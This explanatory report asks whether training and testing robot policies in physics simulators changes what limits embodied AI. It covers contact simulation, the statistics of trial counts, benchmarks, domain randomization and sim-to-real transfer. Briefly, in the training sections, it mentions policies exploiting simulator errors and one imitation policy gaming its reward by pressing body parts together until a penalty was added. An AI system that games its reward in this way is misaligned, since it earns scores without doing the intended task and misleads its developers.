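# Does Training and Testing Robots in Simulators Change the Bottleneck for Embodied AI?

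## What robot simulators do and what a bottleneck is

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a body, physical or simulated. The body may be a wheeled delivery cart, an arm on a workbench or a humanoid with twenty or thirty joints. The program that controls it is called a policy. It is usually a neural network, and it turns sensor readings into motor commands. Companies often use "physical AI" to mean much the same thing. In *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2026) treats physical AI as the broader term because it also covers systems that reason about the physical world without having a body.

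Developers can train a policy on a real robot, but real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Most developers therefore do at least part of the training or testing in a physics simulator, software that uses hand-written equations to compute, step by step, how bodies move and touch. They can drop a simulated robot without damaging anything, run it faster than real time, and run thousands of copies at once. Whether simulators change what holds robots back depends on what they compute and which part of a developer's work they replace.

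### One cycle of a policy

A policy works in a loop. It takes in the latest sensor readings, computes a command and sends it to the motors. The motors move the body, which changes the sensor readings, and the cycle repeats. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes such a loop in a humanoid robot. The inputs are images from head and palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips and the robot's measurements of its own joints. The outputs are commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. Figure's *Helix* describes the company's earlier system, in which one network issued movement commands 200 times a second while a slower network handled high-level goals. Many robot arms now run vision-language-action policies, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions.

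Roboticists write the loop in symbols. At time t the world is in a state s_t, which includes the position and speed of every body. The robot never has all of this information. It receives an observation z_t, combines it with past observations and actions into a belief b_t about the state, and the policy π turns that belief into an action a_t. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define the aim of training as the policy with the highest expected value of

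R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R_t is the reward at step t, a number that encodes the task, such as whether the cup has reached the shelf, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. A simulator replaces the two parts of this loop outside the policy: the physics, which takes the world from s_t to s_{t+1}, and the sensors, which produce z_t from s_t.

### One step of a physics simulator

MuJoCo is a simulator widely used in robotics research. According to the *Simulation* chapter of its documentation, at each step MuJoCo computes the acceleration of everything in the scene from the current state and commands, then advances the state by a fixed time interval. If the interval is one millisecond, a second of simulated time takes 1,000 steps, and a policy that acts 200 times a second gives a new command every fifth step.

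Take a gripper closing on a mug. From the joint angles, the simulator works out where every link, finger and object sits in space. It checks which shapes touch and lists the contacts, such as fingertip against mug and mug against table. It adds up the forces that it can calculate directly, from motors, gravity and springs. What remains is the force at each contact, which MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter calls "the hard part". The equation to solve is

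M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

where M holds the masses and inertias, a is the acceleration of the joints, c covers gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, τ is the force from motors and springs, f is the set of contact forces, and Jᵀ converts contact forces into forces on the joints. Only f and a are unknown. A numerical solver finds f, the acceleration follows, and the simulator uses it to update first the speeds and then the positions. The fingers have moved a fraction of a millimetre, and the next step begins.

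Contact is hard to simulate because real materials deform under pressure and friction is difficult to model exactly. MuJoCo lets bodies sink slightly into each other and then pushes them apart, while many other simulators treat surfaces as perfectly hard. Its developers regard both methods as approximations to reality with different strengths. They also warn that once bodies touch, even a tiny difference between two states grows large over time, both in every rigid-body simulator and in the physical world. Contact is thus one source of the reality gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real world respond to the same actions.

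A simulator must also render images for a policy that uses cameras, though not for one that uses only joint and contact readings. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on its own simulator, describes a renderer that traces rays of light through the scene and computes reflections and shadows from a description of each material. To serve thousands of simulated cameras, the renderer draws their images in a single pass as tiles in one large frame. Rendering still takes a lot of computation. *GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a competing simulator, identifies combining photorealistic images with massively parallel physics as a critical bottleneck for robots that learn from vision.

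Modern simulators are fast because they run on graphics processors, which do the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) runs thousands of simulated environments on a single graphics processor. NVIDIA's earlier simulator, Isaac Gym, kept the whole calculation on the graphics processor instead of copying data back and forth, and cut training times for complex tasks from days to hours. Figure trained the lowest-level controller of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then ran it directly on real robots. It relied on domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the controller works under real conditions.

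### Training a policy and measuring one

MuJoCo's documentation describes using a simulator either to design a control strategy automatically, with the simulator inside an optimization loop, or to assess a strategy before it runs on a physical machine. In training, the policy, a neural network, acts in the simulated world, and a learning algorithm uses the results to adjust the network towards higher reward. Developers can also record human demonstrations inside a simulator and train on those. In testing, the network no longer changes. The developer runs a set of simulated trials, each one attempt at a task from start to finish, and calculates the success rate, the share of trials that succeed.

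These uses make different demands on a simulator. For optimization, according to MuJoCo, "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation", because faster computation allows larger training sets and better results. Training can also tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy trained in an inexact copy of the world can still work on a real robot if it is robust to the differences. But optimization can also exploit errors in the simulator, so a policy may earn a high score with moves that fail on a real robot.

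Measurement needs a score that predicts something. The survey defines the performance gap of a policy as

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected total reward in each environment. If reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for time, J is simply the success rate, and a policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose ten policies all lost the same 30 points. The simulator would be badly wrong about each of them and would still pick out the best. Suppose instead that each lost a different amount: a developer could then choose the wrong one, even if all ten had learned something useful in simulation.

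Training and testing in simulators may therefore move the bottleneck in different directions. Training in simulators reduces the need for recordings from real robots but increases the need for computing power. Testing in simulators shortens the wait to find out whether a change helped, wherever the training data came from. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, a report by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, the Toyota Research Institute ran 47,000 simulated trials and 1,800 real ones, or about 26 to 1, to compare a broadly pretrained policy with policies trained for single tasks.

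### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input that would speed progress most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. An input can be necessary without being the bottleneck. For example, every mobile robot needs a battery, but a robot with a better battery still has to learn how to fold a shirt. For robots that learn their skills, there are five main candidates.

Real data consists of recordings of physical robots at work, often made by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of humanoid challenges describes someone steering a robot through a task hundreds of times before a model is trained on the resulting data. Computing power is needed to generate simulated experience and train larger networks. Testing could also be the bottleneck because, according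 to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, evaluating robots requires either large-scale simulation or actual hardware, and neither is cheap.

Someone also has to build the simulated scenes. Each object needs a collision shape, a mass, a friction value and a surface appearance. MuJoCo's users usually have to split a hollow object like a mug into convex pieces before the simulator can handle it. *Isaac Lab* automatically copies a finished scene thousands of times, but the copies differ only in what the developer varies. Software can now reconstruct some scenes from the real world, which saves some of the manual work.

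The last candidate for the bottleneck is the robot's own sensors and hands. VerWey cites financial analysts who say industry cannot yet mass-produce three parts of a humanoid: touch sensors, torque sensors and a type of precision screw used in actuators. But the subject of the Scientific American interview, who had expected that inserting a key would require force sensing, learned that robots from the company Physical Intelligence did it by vision alone, with more demonstrations.

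How much a faster simulator helps depends on how much of the work it speeds up. Suppose that a share p of a project's development time goes to work that a simulator can accelerate, and that this work becomes k times faster. The accelerated part shrinks to p/k of the original total, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 70% of the time becomes 1,000 times faster, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.0007, and the whole project is only about 3.3 times faster. A simulator with k at 10 would make it 2.7 times faster, and even an infinitely fast one would give only about 3.33. After the thousandfold gain, the part that simulation doesn't speed up takes more than 99% of the remaining time. Halving that part would roughly double the overall speedup, to about 6.6, while another thousandfold gain in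 simulation would add almost nothing.

The 70% is an illustration, and the true share varies by project. The formula also assumes that the amount of work is fixed and that time saved in the simulator isn't later spent on repairs to the robot, so it can overstate the benefit of simulation. It can also understate the benefit, because it doesn't count the things developers attempt in cheap simulated practice that they would never have tried on hardware.

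### Where robots stand

Rivière and Denain assessed fourteen tasks in February 2026, judging each by the best robot of any shape. The table groups their verdicts into navigation and manipulation (moving objects with hands or grippers).

| Stage | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Underwater inspection | Picking varied items in warehouses |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food | None |
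| Validated in the lab | None | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | None | Connecting cables in a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | None | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

They attribute the divide to the fact that navigation tolerates more error. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces to manage, and its results in simulation carry over to reality more reliably. Warehouse picking succeeds because the operator can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but this matters less because they can work twenty hours a day.

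They judge the main limit to be transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Sim-to-real transfer is narrower and means running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot. Most demonstrations show a robot tuned to one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) also ranks generalization as the biggest challenge in robotics, above agility and dexterity.

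*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The added data greatly improved transfer to new homes, but a robot that fails 44% of trials is not yet dependable enough for housework.

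Commercial use of humanoids has grown more slowly than sales. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the third quarter's growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found only one customer-confirmed deployment for Agility Robotics, which listed on Nasdaq in November. The logistics company GXO plans to take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Autonomous vehicles are much further along. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as deployed at mass scale.

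Transfer, however, is a result of other inputs, so calling it the bottleneck leaves open which input would improve it fastest. Researchers disagree about this. Optimists about simulation expect it to let developers overcome the shortage of robot data by buying computing power. Critics argue that experience from real machines remains the scarce input, especially for manipulation. Others focus on hardware and doubt that any amount of training can make up for a hand with no sense of touch. Still others think the slowest step is testing whether a new policy is better than the old one. Developers of learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what happens after a given action, hope to replace much of the hand-written physics and scene building. A separate claim is that general intelligence itself needs a fast stream of sensing and acting. If so, the speed of a robot's sensors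 and motors would limit progress toward general intelligence as well as robotics.

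## Why most robot tests run in simulators

A test on a real robot needs a working machine, a workspace, a set of objects and usually a person to supervise. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as slow, labour-intensive, unsafe at scale and hard to reproduce. A simulator removes most of these difficulties and makes extra trials easy to run, which matters because a success rate measured over a few dozen attempts is very imprecise.

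### What a real trial involves

After each trial with a real robot, someone has to put the scene back as it was. Jangir and colleagues describe researchers who lined up a T-shaped object by hand with 20 set starting positions, and did this again for every policy they compared. A simulator resets a scene by loading each object's saved position and speed.

Real robots also break. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) describes an online service that lets outside developers test policies on its ten robots. Two of its four robot models are cheap but fail much more often than the others. After each failure, staff cancel the run, repair the robot and resume the job. An untested policy can also damage a working robot. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) describes a network of university laboratories that test one another's policies. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator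 tries it in a few scenes, ready to step in. The paper compares this evaluator to the test driver of an autonomous vehicle.

Testing robots on hardware takes a lot of work. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered robot hands, cites a comparison of one general-purpose policy with its rivals that took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour at three institutions. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) names experience and evaluation at scale as the key bottleneck for robots, because every round of development takes time on hardware. World Labs develops robot simulations, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the academic groups describe the same burdens.

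A fair comparison between rival laboratories is harder still. Yakefu and colleagues found that with the same objects, task and policy, the measured success rate could vary from 0% to 100% between runs, depending partly on who set up the scene. People who had recorded the training data got fairly even-handed results, while newcomers who had only read the instructions got unstable ones. The policy's developers got the best scores because they noticed which positions of a box led to success and kept using them, while their placements still looked random.

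RoboChallenge now overlays a reference photograph on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. This has made the results more consistent, although the lighting still changes from day to day and the cameras slowly drift. With a simulator, two laboratories can download the same scene and start from exactly the same state.

### How many papers use only a simulator

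No one seems to have counted simulation-only papers across the whole of robot learning, and the counts for particular subfields vary widely. In *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, Billard, Detry and colleagues (2026) read 347 papers from 2024 on robots that learn from human demonstrations. About two-thirds reported experiments on physical robots, and the rest used only simulation. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 had a real-robot test, which leaves at most 21% without one. *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning* (2021) found only simulated experiments in 8 of 19 papers at a 2020 robot-learning conference. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) found only simulated experiments in 41 of 79 studies on the energy use of robot software.

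Most papers on manipulation still involve a real robot, but a paper can report 2,000 simulated trials and 20 real ones. Chen (2026) writes in *RoboChallenge Annual Report Large Scale Real-Robot Evaluation for Embodied AI* that the "vast majority" of testing for vision-language-action policies happens in simulation, but gives no count. In *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, Reuss (2025) found 164 submissions on such policies to that machine-learning conference, up from nine the year before. About 90% of the papers Reuss discusses used at least one of the simulated benchmarks LIBERO, SIMPLER and CALVIN.

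### The main simulated benchmarks

LIBERO has four suites of ten manipulation tasks each. The suites focus on object positions, object types, goals, and longer tasks with several steps. The standard test runs each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 trials (*SAFE-Pruner*, 2026). At five minutes per trial, one real robot would need about 167 hours. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a common testing tool for 14 benchmarks and cut a LIBERO run from 14 hours to 18 minutes by running the trials in parallel.

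Many policies now score between 95% and 98% on LIBERO, and Reuss considers it basically solved. Researchers have responded with harder versions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that scores above 95% may hide weak robustness. It keeps the original tasks but changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, instruction wording, sensor noise and the robot's starting position. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also changes the target object or the goal, to expose policies that repeat a memorized movement. *CogACT2* (2026) reports results on both, and on RoboDojo, whose 42 simulated tasks include tests of precision and memory.

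RoboCasa and BEHAVIOR cover more household activities. The latest version of RoboCasa has 365 tasks in over 2,000 kitchen scenes, with more than 2,000 hours of teleoperated demonstrations. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 everyday activities, and its developers built the objects and scenes largely by hand. Developers usually train and test their policies on these benchmarks in the same simulated world. Jangir and colleagues object that this may favour specialised policies that exploit one closed world over policies meant for real use.

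SIMPLER copies a few real scenes into a simulator so that developers can test policies trained on real data. RobotArena ∞ automates the copying. Its software takes a video of a real robot, estimates where the camera stood, rebuilds each object in three dimensions, fills in the background and tunes the simulated motors until the arm moves as it did in the recording. The first release compared six policies in 100 such scenes, and people judged more than 8,500 pairs of videos.

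Simulated tests can also guide a policy's development. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a simple simulator, EgoGym, that runs fast enough to score a policy repeatedly during training. They built it because the usual measure, error on held-out demonstrations, poorly predicts how a robot will perform. They then ran 250 real trials of picking up objects and 100 each of opening and closing doors and drawers. The margin of error on the picking score was 7.9 points on the real robot and 1.1 points in EgoGym.

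### Why small tests say so little

A trial that ends in success or failure is like the toss of a biased coin. If a policy's true success rate is p and a developer runs N independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

About 95% of the time, the measured success rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. With a true rate of 50% and 50 trials, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points, so the result is uncertain by about 14 points either way. A policy that succeeds in 25 of 50 trials could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

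| Trials | Margin at a 50% success rate | Robot time at 5 minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 50 minutes |
| 50 | ±14 points | 4 hours |
| 100 | ±10 points | 8 hours |
| 400 | ±5 points | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 83 hours |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 417 hours |

The formula is unreliable when N is small or p is close to 0% or 100%. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen uses instead, puts the lower limit of the success rate at about 72%.

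Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both measurements contain errors. The usual standard is a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of trials needed for each policy is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 50% success rate from 55% takes 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 trials per policy. At five minutes a trial, the two policies together need about 260 robot-hours, or more than six 40-hour weeks. A larger gap takes far fewer trials to detect, about 90 per policy for 50% against 70%. Small differences near 100% are hard to detect even in simulation. Telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300 trials per policy, more than a full run of LIBERO provides.

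Published tests on real robots use far fewer trials than this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) says that practical constraints often limit manipulation tests to between 10 and 60 trials. In Abuelsamen's survey, the most common number of trials per task or condition was ten, and 19 of the 89 papers with a real-robot test didn't say how many trials they ran. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues complained in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) that papers often omit the number of runs, the starting conditions and the definition of success.

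NVIDIA says that most simulated benchmarks also run too few trials to compare two policies. Its own benchmark, *RoboLab* (2026), uses ten trials per task, which leaves a margin of error of about 30 percentage points on each task's score. NVIDIA therefore reports combined scores and recommends at least 100 trials for claims about single tasks, which in simulation takes only more computing time.

Better statistical methods can reduce the number of real trials. A tester can start both policies from the same positions and compare them pair by pair. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap if one policy succeeds and the other fails in 30% of the pairs. A sequential test, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Grading partial progress also helps, because it distinguishes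 a robot that drops a cup just short of the shelf from one that never moved. Abuelsamen reports that a sequential test with graded scores used about 45% fewer hardware trials, and in one case needed 18 trials where pass-or-fail scoring needed 80. A 45% reduction would still leave 143 of the 260 hours.

### More tasks and more homes

These figures are for one task in one place. Suppose a household robot has 20 tasks and its developer wants a separate success rate for each task in each of 30 homes. At 100 trials per combination, testing one policy would take 60,000 trials and 5,000 robot-hours, and each success rate would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points.

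An average over all homes needs fewer trials, but the developer has to spread them out. Let a policy's success rate vary between homes with standard deviation σ around an average of p. With H homes and m trials in each, the standard error of the average is

√(σ²/H + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/(Hm))

More trials in the same homes shrink only the second term. If p is 50% and σ is 20 points, 1,000 trials leave a margin of about 13 points when run in ten homes and about four points when spread over 200. Testing in 200 homes takes much more work, since someone has to take the robot to each one. Claims about unfamiliar objects also require variety, and Abuelsamen calculates that a margin of ten points needs 93 different objects.

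Testing robustness multiplies the number of trials again. Abuelsamen recommends 101 trials for each changed condition, and 101 more under normal conditions, before claiming that a change hurts performance. Testing the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus would then take 808 trials, or about 67 hours on a real robot, for one policy on one task.

### Jang's argument that testing is the bottleneck

The roboticist Eric Jang drew a broader conclusion from this arithmetic in a 2021 essay. Three years earlier, he had opposed research in simulation. Programmers have to add the mess that real rooms already have. A researcher can buy a Rubik's cube, but modelling one that twists properly may take weeks. Jang also thought researchers could judge their progress on the reality gap only by running real robots, so they might as well train on them from the start.

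Jang then spent three years on a project that avoided simulation almost entirely. The project succeeded, but it changed Jang's mind about simulation. Once a robot could do hundreds of things about half the time, the team had no practical way to find out whether a new version was better. Measuring its success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points would take 5,000 trials for each condition, and the robot might operate under thousands or millions of conditions. Jang noted that real experiments rarely came near even 300 trials.

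In Jang's view, this leaves researchers with two ways to make progress. They can make small improvements and run thousands of trials to test each one, or they can look for leaps so large that a few trials reveal them, though such leaps are hard to produce on demand. Testing only a sample of tasks is also risky, because a cooking robot judged by its banana bread may get worse at stir-fries without anyone noticing. Jang concluded that researchers should move as much of the cycle as possible into software, so that they are limited more by how many ideas they have in a day than by how many experiments they can run. Jang favours realistic simulation built from real data, combined with other evidence such as learned world models and records of past trials.

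This argument depends on the size of the improvements. The two models in Figure's home trials scored 56% and 9%, a gap that fewer than 20 trials of each would normally be enough to detect. Testing becomes a bottleneck only when a policy already works fairly well and each change adds a few percentage points.

Whether testing is the bottleneck also depends on how long training takes. On RoboChallenge, adapting a policy to one task typically takes a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, while testing it in ten five-minute trials takes less than an hour. Training is slower only because the test is so small. A comparison that could detect a five-point gap between policies would take over ten times as long as the training.

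Buying more robots can shorten testing. Ten robots would finish 260 hours of trials in 26 hours, but people would also have to reset the scenes and watch for failures. Simulation removes that labour but adds the work of building simulated scenes, and it helps only if policies rank in the same order in simulation as on real robots.

### Shared robots and tests in the field

Laboratories have also tried sharing robots to make real tests cheaper. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023) describes earlier services, including Georgia Tech's Robotarium for swarms of small robots and OffWorld Gym for navigation. In the *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023), contestants sent policies to a cluster of robots that pushed or lifted a cube. Each job lasted about four minutes and contained six or nine trials. Between trials, the robot pushed the cube back towards the middle of its small arena by itself, but this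 method would not work for resetting a sink full of dishes.

AutoEval, a more recent system, automates both the resets and the scoring for a robot arm. According to Abuelsamen, it ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with only three human interventions. At that rate, the comparison of 50% with 55% would take less than four days. But Jangir and colleagues point out that AutoEval covers only five tasks in three fixed scenes. It also records only whether each trial succeeded or failed.

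RoboChallenge offers more variety. Its first benchmark has 30 tabletop tasks, from stacking bowls to plugging in a network cable, with ten trials of each. In the October 2025 results, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of trials and its predecessor π0 in 28%. With 300 trials per model, that gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the success rates for single tasks are much less certain.

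By May 2026 RoboChallenge had run 41,969 trials, according to Chen. That is a large number for real robots, but a parallel LIBERO setup like the one Choi and colleagues built could run as many in under seven hours. RoboChallenge's results are also hard to verify, because developers run their policies on their own computers and send commands to the robots over the internet. Yakefu and colleagues admit that they can't check which model is in control, or whether a person is helping it.

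RoboArena deals with the fairness problem by a different route. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, and says which did better without knowing which is which. The conditions have to match only within each pair, so evaluators can use as many different scenes as they like. A statistical model then gives each policy an ability score θ. In its basic form, the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

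1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Atreya and colleagues add terms for each task's difficulty and for policies that are unusually good or bad at it. A laboratory gets one comparison of its own policies for each comparison it runs for others.

In the first study, seven institutions made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. The evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials, to produce a reference ranking. About 100 comparisons were enough to produce a ranking close to the reference. A conventional test of 17 standard tasks, with 44 trials per policy, matched the reference less well. The reference somewhat favored RoboArena because it came from the same scenes as RoboArena's comparisons.

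Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials by mid-July. RoboArena's first study used only one type of robot arm, and because evaluators choose their own scenes, it is hard to isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle. The network also relies on volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies with too few results.

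Companies can also count successes while robots work for customers. A warehouse arm that made 500 picks an hour would pass 1,560 trials in just over three hours. But the customer bears the consequences of every failure, and conditions may change between tests of different policies. Jang's essay considers a safer version, in which a new policy makes predictions in the background while the existing system stays in control. The essay associates this approach with Tesla's Autopilot. It doesn't reveal what would have happened if the robot had followed the new policy. Full trials during deployment are possible only for robots that are good enough to deploy, and of the manipulation tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed, only warehouse picking had reached that stage.

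## The case that simulation turns a data shortage into a computing problem

Developers can also train policies on cheap simulated trials, and some expect this to end the shortage of robot data. They argue that the shortage exists because real robots gather experience in real time. Each gains at most 24 hours a day, while a developer can run thousands of simulated robots at once and add more by buying processors.

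NVIDIA calls the shortage the "big data gap". In The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics*, a company researcher contrasts the trillions of word fragments that language models train on with the few million hours of teleoperation available for robots, most of it specific to one task. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of AI, estimates that teleoperation yields about three hours of data per robot per day in practice, according to humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026). NVIDIA pictures robot data as a pyramid, with a small, expensive tip of real recordings, a middle layer of simulated data that could grow without limit, and a base of web data. In NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse*, Rev Lebaredian, who runs the company's simulation business, describes an engine that "transforms compute into the high-quality data" robots need.

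Skild AI, which builds one control model for robots of many shapes, goes further. Its *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) puts the need at trillions of examples and estimates that everyone on Earth together would take years to record 100 trillion. That estimate is plausible, since eight billion people recording ten examples a day would need about three and a half years. But the stated need for trillions of examples is based on the team's experience, and nobody has measured how many a general-purpose robot needs.

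Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, since NVIDIA sells the processors and Skild AI sells the trained model. Neither relies on simulation alone. Skild AI pretrains on simulation and internet video, then adds real data from the customer's task. Fan's group recently pretrained a manipulation model on 20,000 hours of data, almost all from videos of people.

The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. If N simulated robots each run at s times real speed for a time T, they gather

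N × s × T

of experience. With 4,096 robots at real speed, one day yields 11 years. A hundred real robots working three hours a day would need about 11 months to match it. The comparison flatters simulation, however, because a teleoperated recording usually shows a person doing the task competently, while a simulated robot that learns by trial and error spends much of its early experience falling over.

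### The standard recipe

Training in simulation starts with a model of one robot that specifies the mass of each link, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor. The simulator then runs thousands of copies in parallel. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single network controlling thousands of virtual Figure 02 humanoids, each with slightly different physical properties, as they cross uneven ground, trip, slip and get shoved.

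Next, the developer writes a reward. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, train a humanoid to imitate recorded human movements. One term of their reward is

exp(−e² / 0.3²)

where e is the typical distance, in metres, between the robot's body parts and where they should be. A perfect match earns 1, an error of 10 centimetres earns 0.89, and an error of 60 centimetres earns only 0.02. Similar terms cover orientation and speed, and penalties discourage jerky commands. Figure also rewards low power use and a human-like gait, because a policy that cares only about speed may settle on an ugly shuffle.

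Rewards can encourage unintended behavior. In an earlier version of this imitation task, a policy with random noise in its commands could score higher by pressing two body parts together to steady them, so developers added a penalty to stop this.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network. In the most common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy tries slightly random actions, and the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. This difference is the advantage, A_t. The update follows the average of

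∇ log π(a_t | z_t) × A_t

where the first factor is the change to the network that would make action a_t more likely after observation z_t. Actions with a positive advantage become more common and the rest become rarer. Any single estimate is very noisy, so the method needs an enormous number of trials, and thousands of parallel robots supply them.

This step reduces the need for robot data. A recording of a dancer shows where the limbs went, but not which motor commands would move a robot's limbs the same way. The policy learns those commands through practice, so nobody has to teleoperate a robot through the dance.

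Finally, the developer copies the network to the real machine. If it works without further training, the transfer is zero-shot. Figure reports zero-shot transfer for its walking controller, but its robots also run a feedback loop that corrects the motor torques about a thousand times a second. That loop compensates for errors in how the simulator models the motors, so the robot's hardware closes part of the reality gap.

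### What domain randomization gains and what it costs

No developer knows the exact friction of every floor or the exact balance of every robot. Domain randomization replaces each such number with a range. Let ξ stand for a full set of simulator parameters and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the developer draws them. The aim is then the policy π that maximizes

E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward in a simulator with parameters ξ. Liao and colleagues draw friction from 0.3 to 1.2, shift the torso's centre of mass by up to five centimetres, and misalign each joint by up to 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. They also add noise to the sensor readings.

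This works because a trick that succeeds at only one friction value loses reward at all the others. If the ranges are wide enough, the real robot falls within the variation the policy trained on. The policy can also adapt as it moves. SuperMimic gives its policy the last ten observations, covering about a fifth of a second. If a foot slides further than the command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery, and the network can learn to respond without anyone measuring the friction.

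A high average return in simulation doesn't guarantee success on the real robot. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the average is 0.95, the return could still be below 0.5 for up to 10% of parameter settings, since (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, and the real robot might be among them. The average also doesn't reflect effects that the simulator leaves out.

The policy pays for its robustness with caution. Imagine a robot running around a bend with a radius r of two metres. It slips if its speed exceeds √(μgr), where μ is friction and g is gravity. If the robot knew that μ was 1.0, it could run at 4.4 metres a second. Suppose instead that μ could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 with equal probability, that the robot can't sense it in advance, and that the reward is the robot's speed, or zero if it slips. A policy that runs at the slipping speed for friction m earns an average reward proportional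 to

√m × (1.2 − m)

This peaks at m = 0.4, or 2.8 metres a second. The robot loses more than a third of its speed on the good floor, and still slips on the 11% of floors with friction below 0.4.

Randomization also slows learning. *BlinkMimic* (Fuyi Chen, 2026), which speeds up the SuperMimic method, warns that a robot may be unable to learn certain moments of a dance or a jump under randomization. If the training program concentrates practice wherever the robot fails, the robot will keep practicing those moments without improving. Developers therefore have to choose ranges wide enough to include the real robot but narrow enough for the robot to learn. Liao and colleagues left out the random shoves that many others use and found that varying the physical parameters was enough for their robot.

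### From a robot hand to humanoid soccer

The recipe first drew wide attention in 2018, when OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block to a series of target positions in a five-fingered robot hand. Training took about 100 years of simulated experience, which 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors generated in about 50 hours. On the real hand, with cameras tracking the block, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row. A policy trained without randomization learned the task in simulation after only about three simulated years, but reached a median of zero targets on the real hand. A year later, OpenAI's hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube after about 13,000 years of simulated training. It finished six of ten trials with moderately scrambled cubes and two of ten with the hardest scrambles.

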